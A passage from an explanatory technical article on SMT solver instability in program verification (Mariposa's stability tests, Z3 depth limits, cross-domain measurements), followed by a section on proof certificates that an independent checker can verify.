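Each method produced 60 variants per query, and the solver had 60 seconds to prove each one. The team calls a query stable if the solver can prove at least 95% of all possible variants, unsolvable if it can prove fewer than 5%, and unstable in between. They chose 60 variants because a query with a true success rate of 95% would pass all 60 only 4.6% of the time. If the three methods give conflicting results, the team counts the query as unstable unless it normally takes nearly the full minute, since a slightly longer limit might be enough to prove it.

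With the newest version of the Z3 solver at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable, and in one project 5.0% were. Changing the seed was the weakest of the three tests in the two projects where the team compared them. In one of these, shuffling alone exposed 36.9% of the unstable queries, while 3.9% showed up only when the seed changed. Dafny and another verification tool had offered repeated runs under new seeds as a stability check, which would have missed much of the instability.

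Updates to the solver also caused instability. Between two versions of Z3, 285 queries went from stable to unstable, and the Mariposa team traced 192 of them to two small edits that changed how the solver sorts parts of a formula.

The order of statements in the input matters because solvers often use it to break ties between equally promising options, as *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024) explains. A small edit can therefore make the search take exponentially longer. The paper distinguishes this instability from poor performance, and many of the users interviewed for it would accept a slower solver if it were more consistent.

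In *A Deeper Look at Depth*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026) trace some failures to the limits that stop a solver from applying a rule forever. Suppose a query states that f(0) is above zero and f(3) is below zero, and gives the rule that f(x + 1) is always greater than f(x). Applying the rule at x = 0, 1 and 2 shows that f(3) is above zero, and this contradiction completes the proof.

Now suppose each use of this rule adds 1 to a term's depth, and the solver doesn't explore terms deeper than 3. It reaches f(2) at depth 2 and f(3) at depth 3. But if a second rule leads from f(0) to f(2) and adds 3, the solver may record f(2) at depth 3. The step to f(3) then exceeds the limit, so the solver returns "unknown". The result depends on which rule the solver applies first, even though the mathematics is the same.

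Cebeci and colleagues changed Z3 to keep the smallest depth it has found for each term. They tested the change on 55 of Mariposa's most persistently unstable queries, with 100 versions of each. "Unknown" results fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts hardly changed, from 1,813 to 1,779, so the change fixes one cause of instability and leaves others.

The problem also occurs outside program verification and with solvers other than Z3. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) shuffled the statements in queries from three areas and ran two solvers on the resulting versions, about 60,000 in all. Between 0% and 29% of the original queries were unstable, depending on the area, solver and difficulty. Solving times tended to vary more for harder queries, even relative to their longer averages. Some queries took nearly sixteen minutes in their original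 order and almost no time in a better one.

### Certificates that others can check

One successful run is enough only if the solver is sound, and solvers can have bugs. A proof certificate reduces the reliance on the solver's soundness because the solver writes out its proof in a form that a separate program can check. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the checker can be simpler than the solver. It also doesn't matter which seed led to the proof.

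When Goel and Sakallah's program, IC3PO, proves a protocol safe, it prints an inductive invariant, a statement that holds when the protocol starts, remains true after every possible step and implies that the protocol is safe. A checker such as the Ivy verifier only has to confirm those three properties. However, IC3PO also uses Ivy's compiler to read the protocol, so a bug in that compiler could cause both programs to give wrong results, much as the pooling bug did with two verifiers.

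Certificates also exist for neural networks, but Zhou and colleagues note that they are specific to one verifier and can't be used to test most others. Planted counterexamples work with any verifier, including one whose code is secret.

A certificate for the Lipschitz ball could be short, containing the original controller, the list of scenarios, the margin and the derivation of L. An outsider could simulate the controller to confirm the margin, check the derivation and calculate the radius without repeating the search for the controller or knowing its seed. This wouldn't show that the scenarios were the right ones to test. For the language model, the certificate would also have to list the value of L as an assumption.
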